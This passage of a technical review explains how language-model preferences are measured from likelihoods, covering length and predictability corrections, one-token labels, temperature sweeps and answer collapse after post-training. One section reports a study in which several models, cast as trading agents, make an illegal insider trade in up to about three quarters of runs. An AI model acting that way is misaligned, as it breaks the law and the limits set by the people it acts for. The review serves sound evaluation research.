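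Comparing the second and third rows helps separate the two explanations, since the correct description is short in both. Lengthening the wrong descriptions lowered GPT-4o's score by about 18 points, although the extra details should have made them easier to reject. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score did not fall, but it rose by 15 points when the correct description was long and the wrong ones became shorter, so the evidence of a length bias is mixed for this model.

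Atabuzzaman and colleagues also looked for where in a model the preference arises. They calculated the probabilities of the option letters after each layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 200 bird questions with a short correct answer. The early layers had no consistent preference for the long wrong answers, but one appeared at about layer 14, well before the output. Blurring the images made the bias stronger. They conclude that the models have learned to treat length as a sign of a good answer and rely on it when the visual evidence is weak. They cite earlier work that found a bias towards wordy options in text-only models.

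Models could learn this from tests in which the correct answers tend to be more detailed. According to research cited by Janeiro and colleagues, models do exploit this pattern. Another possible cause is attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens. Li and colleagues found that products with longer titles in a customer's history received more total attention because they had more tokens.

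Reward models, which developers use in training to score other models' replies, can also be biased by length, even though they give each text a single score rather than adding up token probabilities. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that, in a set of comparisons about utilitarianism, all the models it analysed favoured the longer of two candidates by 0.07 to 0.14 nats for each extra token. Ten extra tokens would multiply the odds in its favour by about 2 to 4. However, adjusting for length changed accuracy by no more than 3 points.

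Single-token labels remove the arithmetic bias but not a learned preference for long options, which also affects the model's sampled choices. To detect this preference, a researcher can ask each question twice, swapping which option has the longer description. A model that picks the longer description both times is responding to its length or detail.

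## Which corrections for length and predictability work?

Summed log-probabilities favour short answers, and per-token averages can favour long ones. Researchers have tried to make written answers comparable by adjusting the scores afterwards, or by changing the options or the reply format so that the scores need no adjustment.

### The formulas

Write ℓ for the log-likelihood of an answer s after the question x, and n for its number of tokens. The simplest correction is the per-token average:

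ℓ / n

Averaging an answer's log-probability over its tokens stops it from losing just because it has more tokens, and needs no extra run of the model. But tokens that are easy to predict raise the average, whatever the answer says. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), which scores options such as "moves" (one token) and "stays still" (three), rejects averaging because it replaces a bias towards short options with one towards predictable options.

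The average also depends on the tokeniser. Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Metrics*, point out that two models can give every string the same likelihood and still have different per-token scores, because they split the text differently. Dividing by the number of bytes, b, avoids this:

ℓ / b

One correction divides an answer's log-probability by its length in bytes. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe this in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* as the length-normalised score in lm-eval, the testing program they maintain. Some researchers use characters instead, which gives the same count for unaccented English. Neither method corrects for predictability, since a long word that the model expects adds many bytes but barely lowers the log-probability.

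A third formula has an adjustable exponent, α:

ℓ / n^α

Setting α to 0 gives the sum of the token log-probabilities, setting it to 1 gives the per-token average, and values in between partially correct for length. A researcher can tune α on questions with known answers, but not on preference questions, which have none.

The fourth correction, pointwise mutual information (PMI), subtracts the answer's log-likelihood without the question:

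ℓ − ln P(s | neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt may be an empty string, a start-of-text marker or a word such as "Answer:". Extra tokens and rare words lower an answer's probability after both the question and the neutral prompt, so much of their effect cancels when PMI compares the two. PMI requires a second run of the model, and its result depends on the neutral prompt. It can also give a high score to an answer that the model would hardly ever give, if that answer is even less likely without the question.

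### One set of likelihoods, three winners

The next table applies three of these scores to the same answers. The numbers are illustrative.

| Answer | Tokens | Log-likelihood (sum) | Log-likelihood without the question | Per-token average | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | **−3.0** | −3.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Y | 6 | −4.8 | −5.5 | **−0.8** | 0.7 |
| Z | 5 | −7.0 | −12.0 | −1.4 | **5.0** |

X has the highest summed log-probability, Y has the highest per-token average and Z has the highest PMI. With an adjustable length exponent α, X wins if α is below 0.43 and Y wins if it is above. The winner per byte depends on how the options are spelled. If X, Y and Z are 10, 18 and 35 bytes long, their per-byte scores are −0.30, −0.27 and −0.20, so Z wins.

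These scores disagree because they measure different things. The sum gives the probability that the model writes exactly this string, which is 5.0% for X, 0.8% for Y and 0.09% for Z. The per-token average shows how predictable a typical token is, and the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 45% for Y, 25% for Z and 22% for X. PMI measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. The question makes Z 148 times as likely, Y 2.0 times and X 1.6 times, but the model is still about 55 times as likely to write X as Z.

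None of these scores is guaranteed to equal the preference, because each is computed from a single reply, while the action likelihood adds up the probabilities of all replies that pick the option. An ideal correction would remove the wording term, ln P(s | a, x), which an answer's length only roughly indicates.

PMI can remove the wording exactly, but it removes something else too. Splitting both log-likelihoods into a choice and a wording gives

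PMI = [ ln P(a | x) − ln P(a) ] + [ ln P(s | a, x) − ln P(s | a) ]

where the terms without x are probabilities under the neutral prompt. If the question doesn't affect how the model words a given choice, the second bracket is zero. The first bracket is then the change in the choice's log-probability, not its level. Suppose a model picks the poem 80% of the time under both prompts. PMI is then zero for the poem and for the sorting, so the model appears to have no preference. On a science test, it makes sense to discard a tendency that has nothing to do with the question. In a preference experiment, that tendency may be what the researcher wants to measure.

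Averaging log-likelihood per token also weakens the measured preference, even between answers of equal length. Dividing the log-likelihood of an n-token answer by n has the same effect as a sequence-level temperature of n. If the log-likelihoods of two ten-token answers differ by 5 nats, the more likely answer has a 99.3% probability of being preferred when computed from the sums, but only 62% when computed from the per-token averages.

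### Tests with right answers

In *Punching Above Their Weight*, Sood and Savelka (2026) compared summing with averaging by token and by character. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the correct answers to five tests, then scored every option on new questions. The table shows the largest model's accuracy.

| Test | Sum | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 61.7% | 78.1% | 80.2% |
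| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 64.6% | 68.5% | 68.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 81.5% | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| SciQ (science) | 94.5% | 94.7% | 95.8% |
| WinoGrande (filling a blank) | 72.8% | 72.2% | not reported |

On HellaSwag, averaging over length mattered far more than whether length was measured in tokens or characters. Averaging per character scored about 2 points higher than averaging per token at all four model sizes, but on ARC-Challenge, averaging per token did slightly better for the three smaller models. WinoGrande's options fill the same blank in the same sentence, so there is little difference in length to correct.

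The same correction can raise accuracy on one test and lower it on another. Pimentel and colleagues found that per-byte averaging raised the accuracy of Llama 2 70B, now an old model, from 64.8% to 83.8% on HellaSwag but lowered it from 50.8% to 47.0% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Right and wrong options had similar lengths in both tests. On HellaSwag, a smaller model, Mistral 7B, picked options that were too short when scores were summed, and averaging reduced this bias. On MedQA, averaging seemed to introduce a length bias.

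Test designers often choose a correction separately for each test. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) averages scores by character on HellaSwag and four other tests, uses pointwise mutual information (PMI) on three more, and leaves scores uncorrected on a grammar test.

### When corrections trade one bias for another

Atabuzzaman and colleagues also tested corrections on their photograph questions, where models tend to favor long descriptions, whereas summed likelihoods favor short ones. The next table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on bird questions that don't name the species.

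| Score | Right description short, wrong ones long | Right description long, wrong ones short |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 26.6% | 93.4% |
| PMI | 46.5% | 74.5% |
| Length exponent α = 1 | 41.9% | 85.8% |
| Length exponent α = 0.1 | 30.5% | 92.2% |

Every correction helped when the right description was short and hurt when it was long. Across four sets of bird and dog questions, the change, averaged over the two conditions, ranged from −2.0 to +0.5 points for PMI and from +0.8 to +4.7 points for full length normalisation.

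Length normalisation helped short options, which is odd because dividing a negative score by a larger number brings it closer to zero and should help long ones. The uncorrected accuracy matches that of ordinary lettered answers, so part of the change may come from scoring the descriptions instead of the letters.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues found a method that raised accuracy in both conditions, but it required knowing whether the right answer was short or long, and a preference question has no right answer.

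Li and colleagues found that length normalisation moved the bias in product recommendations from short titles to long ones. They also varied the normalisation exponent, α, for toys and office products. Accuracy fell as α rose, and was best near zero, where the model still recommended too many short titles. Tuning a correction for accuracy can therefore leave the length bias in place.

One correction takes a weighted average of the tokens' log-probabilities. Each token's weight is log₂ k, where k is the number of tokens that could come next, given a list of valid titles. A token with only one valid alternative therefore has a weight of 1, and a token with none has a weight of 0. Removing this correction from the full method lowered a ranking score for toys from 0.0195 to 0.0130.

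The weights can still distort a preference. In the earlier example, "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door" each have a probability of 0.3. For each answer that starts with "tap", the model chooses between two tokens twice, so the answer scores ln(0.3)/2, or −0.60. For "close door", it makes one such choice, so the score is ln(0.3), or −1.20. The correction therefore favours the two "tap" answers even though the model is equally likely to write any of the three.

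### When the correction decides the conclusion

Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Retrieval to Weights* whether a model trained on what a person has read would answer questions as that person does. They collected web pages from participants' search histories and trained a separate version of Qwen3-0.6B for each person. They compared 138 participants' answers to 36 knowledge questions with their models' answers.

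Training raised the share of matching answers by 5.0 percentage points when scored with per-token averages. With per-token PMI, the share fell by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Wigbels and colleagues attribute the gain under averaging to the models' preference for generic answer strings. A researcher using only averages would have concluded that training made the models choose more like their participants.

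*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) measured the values of eight models from the likelihoods of possible replies to various scenarios, and compared these with the models' scores on a 40-item values questionnaire. The average correlation was 0.31 using summed log-likelihoods and −0.04 using per-token averages. The main finding, that the questionnaire agreed much better with a shorter version of itself (0.74) than with the replies, held under both scores.

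Because the choice of score can change a result this much, a researcher who chooses one after seeing the results can select whichever score gives the conclusion they want. *Consistency Without Alignment* guards against this by naming PMI as the main score in advance and calculating the sum and the per-token average in the same run.

### Matching the options or adding up paraphrases

If all options have the same number of tokens, the sum and the per-token average rank them identically. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can identify the numerical precision they run at. Its options, such as "16-bit", have equal token counts, and it compares plain sums.

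Researchers have to count each option's tokens as they appear in the prompt, because a leading space can change how the option is split. Options with the same number of tokens for one model may have different numbers for another. Options of equal length can also differ in how predictable their wording is. If "16-bit" is more common in the training text than the other options, it may score higher for that reason alone.

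Options need to match in length from the start, because trimming them later can remove what distinguishes them. When Li and colleagues cut or padded every product title to four tokens, one ranking score stayed at 0.0123 for toys but fell from 0.0105 to 0.0060 for office products.

Adding up paraphrases addresses the wording problem directly. The researcher writes several replies for each option and adds their probabilities (not their log-probabilities), which approximates the action likelihood from below. The difficulty is coverage. In the earlier illustration, a model prefers X to Y by 70 to 30, with ten wordings of X at 0.07 each and two of Y at 0.15 each. Suppose the researcher has found both wordings of Y:

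| Wordings of X included | Total for X | Total for Y | X's measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 41% |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 54% |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70% |

With five wordings, X leads, but the unlisted replies have a total probability of 0.35, more than enough to reverse the result. With eight wordings, the unlisted replies total only 0.14, so X would still lead even if all of them counted toward Y.

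The strings must also not overlap. If the score leaves out the token that ends the reply, the probability of "The poem" already includes that of "The poem, please", so adding the two counts some replies twice.

Researchers also have to decide which replies mean the same thing. Biderman and colleagues call this the "Key Problem" of testing language models, because the best automatic tools for doing it are language models. Full sentences have too many possible wordings to list. Researchers can avoid listing them by counting sampled replies, but they still have to classify those replies by meaning.

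### One-token labels

Labels such as "A" and "B" remove differences in answer length, but they work only if the model can connect each label with its option. Sood and Savelka tested this before doing any training of their own. Qwen3-0.6B averaged 40.7% across their five tests when they read the letter probabilities and 51.8% when they compared the likelihoods of full answers. Random guessing would have averaged 35%. The 8-billion-parameter model did better with letters, averaging 82.6% against 68.5% with full answers.

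Biderman and colleagues found the same split among older base models on ARC-Challenge. Listing lettered options instead of scoring the written answers raised Mixtral 8x7B's accuracy from 56.7% to 81.3% but lowered Falcon 7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%, about the level of chance.

Training can also leave a model better at a task in one answer format than in another. After Sood and Savelka trained the 8-billion-parameter model to answer HellaSwag questions with a letter, it scored 95.5% in that format. When they instead ranked the written endings by the same model's per-character likelihoods, it scored 74.8%.

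The most probable label may also differ from the answer the model would write. In experiments cited by Wigbels and colleagues, the option with the highest first-token probability often differed from the one in the model's written reply, and the mismatch was larger in models that followed instructions less well. The written answers also changed less than the first-token choices when the researchers reordered the options or altered the question. Sood and Savelka cite a study in which accuracy changed by up to 11% depending on whether the tokeniser joined the space after "Answer:" to the answer letter.

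Wigbels and colleagues saw an extreme case in their own models, which they had trained on web pages and not on instructions. On a set of control questions with four options, accuracy was at chance when measured by letter probabilities but 70% to 72% when measured by the likelihoods of the option texts, so the letter probabilities did not reflect knowledge that the models had.

Ahnert and colleagues also tested how well eight readouts predicted people's answers to political surveys. They scored the predictions with the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and here gives every answer option equal weight. Making the model fill in a form that accepted only valid options scored higher than using first-token probabilities, by 0.15 for votes in the 2016 US election and by 0.24 and 0.22 for two German elections. On a US survey of social attitudes, the gain was only 0.015 and not statistically significant.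 Placing "My answer is" before the label raised the score by at most 0.07 in the elections and lowered it slightly on the attitude survey.

Ahnert and colleagues recommend against readouts based on token probabilities, but these readouts scored worse partly because they gave more invalid answers, which counted as wrong. The study also compared readouts with people's answers rather than the model's own choices. To check a readout against the model's choices, a researcher can let the model answer some of the questions freely at T = 1 and compare the share of written answers that choose each option with that option's label probability.

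Asking about each option separately also gives a one-token answer, "Yes" or "No", and the model doesn't have to compare long and short options directly. Atabuzzaman and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, choosing the description with the highest probability of "Yes". On the bird questions in the earlier table, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 62.8% when the right description was short and fell from 93.4% to 45.7% when it was long, so the model now did better when the right description was short. When all four descriptions were long, accuracy fell from 64.9% to 58.4%.

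## What do experiments find when only the temperature is changed?

When a model answers with a single token, a higher temperature makes its choices less consistent but cannot change which answer is more likely after a given prompt. Measures that use only the order of the options should therefore stay stable as temperature changes, while measures of how often a model does something should change. Temperature can also determine whether a model passes a test with a fixed threshold. Suppose a safety test fails any model that breaks a rule in more than 10% of runs, and a model's logits favour obeying the rule by 1 nat. The model breaks the rule in 8% of runs at T = 0.4 and passes, but in 27% at T = 1 and fails.

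For longer answers, theory doesn't guarantee that changing the temperature preserves even their ranking, so only experiments can show what happens. In most studies that varied the temperature, the researchers were investigating something else and wanted to check that their main result didn't depend on it.

### Rankings of options

In the Utility Engineering study, Mazeika and colleagues varied the temperature for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. For both models, the mean utilities fitted at different temperatures correlated with each other at above 0.99.

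That is expected for one-token answers, but the test is easy to pass because a Pearson correlation stays the same when every value on one side is multiplied by the same positive number. If halving the temperature had doubled every gap between utilities, the correlation would still have been exactly 1. The result shows that the outcomes kept their relative positions, but not whether the preferences looked stronger or weaker.

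GPT-4o's utilities were more sensitive to the number of samples per prompt than to the temperature, probably because sampling error affects each comparison separately, raising some utilities and lowering others, whereas temperature widens or narrows all the gaps between them together. Having a large set of outcomes also helps at low temperatures. Even if the model gives the same answer every time it compares a given pair, an outcome's position can still be estimated from which other outcomes the model prefers it to.

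*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) studied how a model's preferences depend on the task it is doing when it chooses, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. Models compared 15 countries on six questions, including which has better vibes and which has a higher life expectancy. Each country gained a point for every comparison it won and lost a point for every one it lost. The main experiment used T = 1, with five task settings and 20 repeats of every pair in both orders.

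One experiment reran Llama 3.3 70B at temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and compared each set of country rankings with the set at T = 1. From 0.2 to 0.8, the average rank correlation was 0.992 or 0.993, and countries moved by about a fifth of a place. The rankings differed from those at T = 1 no more at 0.2 than at 0.8, which suggests that most of this movement was sampling noise. In tests on the individual decisions, eight of 150 comparisons with T = 1 were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce seven or eight. Changing the task setting for the same model gave 22 significant results out of 60.

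The drift was largest at T = 0, with an average correlation of 0.976 and a movement of about half a place. Greedy decoding could have caused this, because it turns slight leanings into unanimous choices. The smaller sample could have too, because Trhlik and colleagues ran each prompt only once at T = 0, so a country's rank on one question in one setting depended on 28 answers instead of 560. The experiment can't separate the effect of greedy decoding from that of the smaller sample.

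The one-token guarantee doesn't cover these rankings, because the model wrote up to 768 tokens of reasoning before it chose. The rankings still barely changed with temperature, so randomness in the reasoning had little effect on them. The model may choose the same country however it words its reasoning, or the reasoning may flip many individual choices in ways that cancel out over hundreds of answers. A ranking built from totals looks the same in either case. The sweep also covered only one model and only the country comparisons, so it didn't test how temperature affects the utilities that Trhlik and colleagues fitted in a second experiment.

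### Rankings of models

Benchmarks usually rank models rather than the options within one model. For *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) wrote 224 short scenarios, each with two acceptable courses of action. Half set sacred values against secular ones, and half set obedience against emancipation. A model's score is the share of its answers that express secular or emancipative values.

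Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models at T = 0, with 30 or 50 runs per scenario, and tested 11 of them again at the temperature each vendor recommends. On both kinds of values, the two rankings of the 11 models agreed more closely than at least 95% of randomly generated pairs of rankings. This is a weak test, as they acknowledge. With 11 models, a rank correlation of about 0.54 is enough to pass it.

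Monotone rescaling can't explain this agreement, because it preserves the order of options within each prompt, but a model's score is an average over about 112 prompts. Suppose that at T = 1 one model picks the secular option 60% of the time in every scenario, while another picks it 90% of the time in seven scenarios out of ten and 10% of the time in the other three. The second model scores higher, by 66% to 60%. At T = 0, with the same logits, the first model scores higher, by 100% to 70%.

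Something about the models themselves must therefore have kept the ranking fairly stable. One conjecture is that most of their logit gaps are large, so they give nearly the same answers at both temperatures and their scores barely change. The typical model repeated its own answer in about 99.5% of runs at T = 0, but this doesn't test the conjecture, because greedy decoding gives nearly identical answers even when the gap is small.

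The fixed order of the options may also have contributed to the agreement between the rankings at the two temperatures. The secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that Didenko and colleagues could classify automatically. A model that consistently favored the second option would therefore score higher at both temperatures for a reason unrelated to values. A pilot found no substantial order effects, but the records don't include its sample size or the models it used.

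### Rates in an insider-trading scenario

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, measured how often models break a rule. They used a published scenario in which a scripted history puts the model in the role of a trading agent that can make an illegal insider trade. A program checks the model's next message for the trade. They ran seven models at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with 300 runs at each temperature and no top-p truncation.

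| Model | Share of runs with the illegal trade |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | about 0% at every temperature |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 59% to 76%, falling slightly as T rises |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at T = 0, about 30% from T = 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at T = 0, 53.3% at T = 0.6, lower above that |

Changing only the temperature moved DeepSeek's rate by 48 percentage points. The six models still ranked the same at T = 0 and T = 0.6, with Mistral first, DeepSeek second, Qwen third and the other three tied at zero. A researcher who reported only the ranking would have missed a tenfold difference in one model's rate.

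These changes are consistent with higher temperatures making choices more even. As the temperature rose, trading became more common in the two models that rarely traded at T = 0, and slightly less common in the one that usually did. Market shares in Sun and Zhang's diaper experiment also moved towards an even split. A result of zero at every temperature is consistent with a very large logit gap, though GPT-5's result would look the same if the provider had ignored the temperature setting.

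A simple mechanism could produce a tenfold increase. If a single token settled the decision and the logit for refusing were 0.3 nats higher than the logit for trading, the model would trade in 5% of runs at T = 0.1 and 38% at T = 0.6. Qwen's results are fairly close to such a curve. A gap of 0.59 nats, which gives 30% at T = 0.7, would give 12% at T = 0.3 and 36% at T = 1, compared with measured rates of above 16% and about 30%. Libert and colleagues found that repeated batches of 300 runs at one temperature differed by 3 to 10 percentage points, so these differences are about as large as the noise.

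The one-token formula fits DeepSeek less well, because the formula's curve approaches 50% steadily and never turns down, while DeepSeek's results peak and then decline. This pattern suggests that several steps led to the decision, or that the model had more than two options. Some of the decline could again be noise.

The formula fails most clearly at T = 0. Greedy decoding should produce the same message every time, so each model's rate should be exactly 0% or 100%. DeepSeek traded in 5.3% of runs, and Mistral in no more than 76%. Lowering the temperature also didn't reduce the differences between repeated batches of runs. One cause, according to Didenko and colleagues, is that hosted models are not fully deterministic at T = 0, partly because the provider groups requests together for processing and the grouping can affect the calculation. They cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI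 company, in which 1,000 runs of one large model at T = 0 produced 80 different texts. With software that removes the effect of the grouping, all 1,000 were identical.

Such tiny numerical differences matter only where two tokens are almost tied. A long message has more near-ties than a short answer, and one changed token can change the rest of the text. This may be why Mistral so often gave different results across repeated runs at T = 0, while the models in GYROval, which only had to pick one of two options, rarely did. The models and tasks also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

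The wording of the scenario had a larger effect than the temperature. Libert and colleagues held the temperature at 0.7 and changed the scenario's names, formatting and phrasing, but not the decision. DeepSeek's rate varied by 71 percentage points across the versions. The rate for Llama 3.3 70B, the seventh model, ranged from 0% to 89%.

### Sensitivity to expected utility

A fourth kind of measure describes how reliably a model picks the option that is best by its own lights. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, assumes that each option r has an expected utility η(r), the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by how likely the model treats them as being. The probability of choosing r is then

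P(r) = exp(α η(r)) / Σₛ exp(α η(s)), summed over every option s on the menu

The sensitivity α is zero if the model chooses at random, and grows without limit as the model gets closer to always choosing the best option. If two options differ by 0.02 in expected utility, the model chooses the better one 74% of the time when α is 52 and 90% of the time when α is 110. Estimating α doesn't require correct answers, because the statistical fit also estimates the beliefs and utilities from the choices. Those estimates are poor, but the estimate of α is much better.

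This is the softmax formula again, with α in place of Buchanan and Foster's κ/τ. If a model answered in one token and its logits followed the fitted utilities exactly, α would be inversely proportional to the temperature.

Helzner gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old, two tasks. They chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation, and which of several gambles to take. The gambles paid between $0 and $3 depending on a draw from an urn, whose contents were sometimes partly unknown. Each menu had two to four items from a pool of 30. At each of five temperatures, the model saw about 100 menus in three different orders, making about 300 choices. The temperatures ran from 0 to 1.5 for GPT-4o and from 0 to 1 for Claude, the maximum Anthropic allows.

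The table shows the estimated change in α for each one-point rise in temperature, and the range that has a 90% probability of containing the true change under Helzner's model.

| Model and task | Change in α per unit of temperature | 90% interval | Probability that α falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 99% |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 56% |
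| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 77% |

In both the insurance and urn tasks, GPT-4o's choices followed expected utility less closely as the temperature rose. The data strongly support an overall decline in α, which measures how closely choices follow expected utility, but the probability that α fell at every temperature step is only 12% for insurance and 9% for urns. These conclusions held when Helzner refitted the data under three other starting assumptions about α.

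The decline was also much gentler than the one-token formula implies. The next table compares GPT-4o's fitted values in the urn task with two illustrative curves. The first makes α inversely proportional to temperature. The second adds noise that temperature doesn't affect, so that 1/α² equals a constant plus a multiple of T².

| Temperature | Fitted α | 90% interval | Proportional to 1/T | With fixed noise added |
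|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 74 to 167 | infinite | 110 (matched) |
| 0.3 | 107 | 73 to 164 | 261 | 103 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 65 to 155 | 112 | 83 |
| 1.0 | 84 | 57 to 126 | 78 | 69 |
| 1.5 | 52 | 36 to 80 | 52 (matched) | 52 (matched) |

The first curve fails at low temperatures, while the second stays inside every interval. Fixed noise is plausible because a model's choices will never match a fitted utility function perfectly, even without sampling noise. But many other curves would also fit inside the intervals, and Helzner's starting assumptions put 90% of the probability on values of α between 10 and 124, which lowers the highest estimates.

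For Claude, the estimates of α showed no clear trend. In the insurance task, they were 71, 53, 73, 71 and 55 as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. Temperature may still have had an effect. Helzner calculated that the experiment could reliably detect a change in this task only if α shifted by at least 36 units between T = 0 and T = 1, roughly half of Claude's average of 67.5. It would probably have missed even an effect as large as GPT-4o's in the same task, about 25 units. Helzner made this calculation only for the insurance task, and treats the urn result as inconclusive because its interval includes zero.

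The evidence that GPT-4o and Claude respond differently to temperature is weak. In the insurance task, the probability that α fell faster for GPT-4o than for Claude is 82%, with or without GPT-4o's results at T = 1.5. In the urn task, more than half of GPT-4o's decline came between T = 1 and T = 1.5, a range in which Claude could not be tested.

It is also unclear which part of the process became noisier. The model first wrote a short assessment of each claim or gamble, then chose among the assessed options. Helzner used the same temperature for both steps and had the model write new assessments at each temperature. Another program converted the assessments into numbers, which the statistical fit used to estimate expected utilities. A fall in α could therefore mean that the choices became more random, that the assessments became less consistent, or that the numbers represented the assessments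 less accurately. The decline appeared in both tasks, so something peculiar to insurance claims is less likely to have caused it, but both tasks used the same two steps, so comparing them doesn't show which step was responsible. Keeping one set of assessments and changing the temperature only for the choice would help separate these causes.

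## Why do post-trained models often give one answer every time, and can temperature undo it?

Most models in everyday use have gone through post-training, in which developers further train a text-prediction model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. When asked the same question a hundred times, such a model will often give the same answer every time. By the one-token formula, this implies a large logit gap, but a large gap doesn't necessarily reflect a strong preference, because large gaps also appear when the model has nothing to prefer.

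### Sampling from a stated distribution

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o how often to give each answer, for example A 70% of the time and B 30%. They then asked for one answer in each of 200 separate calls at T = 1.

| Distribution requested | Answers in 200 calls |
|---|---|
| A 70%, B 30% | A every time |
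| A 30%, B 70% | B every time |
| Three options at 50%, 30% and 20% | The first option 98% of the time |
| 1 and 5 equally often, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 every time |
| 1 to 5, all equally often | One number 94% of the time |

When asked for a mixture of answers, GPT-4o gave one of the most likely answers in that mixture. When Jang and colleagues asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%. The instruction clearly affected the output, since GPT-4o never gave the forbidden numbers, and swapping the percentages for A and B switched its answer from A to B.

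They also read the token probabilities. For the 70/30 request, the logit for A was 14.75 nats higher than the logit for B. Without any instruction about percentages the gap was 6.5 nats, so asking for a mixture made the answer more certain. The temperature that would turn a gap into the requested ratio is

T = gap / ln(requested ratio)

A 70/30 split would need a temperature of 14.75 / 0.847, or about 17. The interface allowed at most 2, and at T = 2 the model would still choose B only about once in 1,600 answers. Removing the limit wouldn't help much. At T = 17, only about one reply in 22,000 would be a valid label in the earlier illustration, which had 100,000 other tokens at a logit of 0 and the top label at 20.

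Applying the formula to the two most likely options in each of their other requests gives very different temperatures.

| Distribution requested | Logit gap | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 3.75 nats | 7.3 |
| 70%, 30% | 14.75 nats | 17 |
| 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | more than 16 nats | more than 55 |
| 1 and 5 equally often | 9.21 nats | infinite |

No single temperature gives GPT-4o the right distribution on all four requests. One would if the model's logits were those of the right distribution multiplied by the same constant factor each time.

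Newer models differ a lot in how often they repeat one answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 as its random number in all 200 calls. GPT-5.4 gave its most common number, 73, only 11% of the time, and gave its most common answer to the 70/30 request 77% of the time.

### What post-training changes

To find out where the collapse comes from, Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on five requested distributions. They scored each model by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and observed shares. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the distributions have no answer in common.

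| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

A model that always gave the single most likely answer would score 0.54 on these five requests, so the post-trained Qwen model had collapsed completely. The base models weren't reliable either, and all three missed both uneven five-option targets by a wide margin. Llama was an exception to the pattern on the 70/30 target, where post-training reduced its distance from 0.15 to 0.02.

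The base models saw three worked examples in their prompts and the post-trained models saw none, which could account for part of the gap between them. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the weights. They took the difference between the weights of the base and post-trained Qwen models and added varying amounts of it to the base model. Adding the full difference raised the distance from 0.20 to 0.46 and the average probability of the top answer from 59% to 85%. Adding 1.25 times the difference raised them to 0.52 and 95%.

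The collapse built up gradually in OLMo 2, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage of training. The distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example replies, 0.411 after training on pairs of better and worse replies, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures don't show what any stage would do alone. More training doesn't always have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 7B trained further on large amounts of text, mostly code, scored 0.168, slightly better than its base.

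Post-training can also make a model strongly prefer one option when the choice makes almost no difference to the result. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, studied the first token of solutions to mathematics problems, such as "First" or "Let". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its top-ranked first token an average probability of 65%, about 50,000 times that of the twentieth-ranked token. The model solved 87.7% of problems when forced to begin with the top-ranked token and 85.4% when forced to begin with the twentieth. The post-trained version of Gemma 4 31B put almost all its probability on one first token, while the base model spread it more widely.

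Kim and No also observed the top token's probability rise during reinforcement learning. They point out that this training gives every token in a successful solution the same credit, even an opening word that contributed nothing, and that a common opening word receives this credit more often. But a common opening word also appears in more of the failed solutions, so this is probably not the full explanation. Still, the result shows that a model can give one option nearly all the probability even when the options differ little in quality.

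### Choices made after reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If r is one possible reasoning text, or trace, the probability of choosing option a is

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r), summed over every trace r

The choice distribution is therefore a mixture over traces. Suppose 60% of a model's traces end by favouring the poem, and the final label matches the trace's conclusion 99.9% of the time. The model picks the poem in 60% of replies, which is a log-odds of 0.4 nats. But the label probabilities after a single trace give the poem either 99.9% or 0.1%, a log-odds of 6.9 nats in either direction. Recovering the 60% requires averaging over many traces, as with Sun and Zhang's "model belief". Temperature acts mostly by changing which traces the model writes, so multiplying the log-odds by T no longer corrects for it.

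Reasoning adds randomness only if it varies between replies in ways that affect the choice. In one test, Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to write down a random number between 0 and 1 and pick an answer based on it, choosing A if the number was below 0.7. In 200 replies the numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so the answer was always A.

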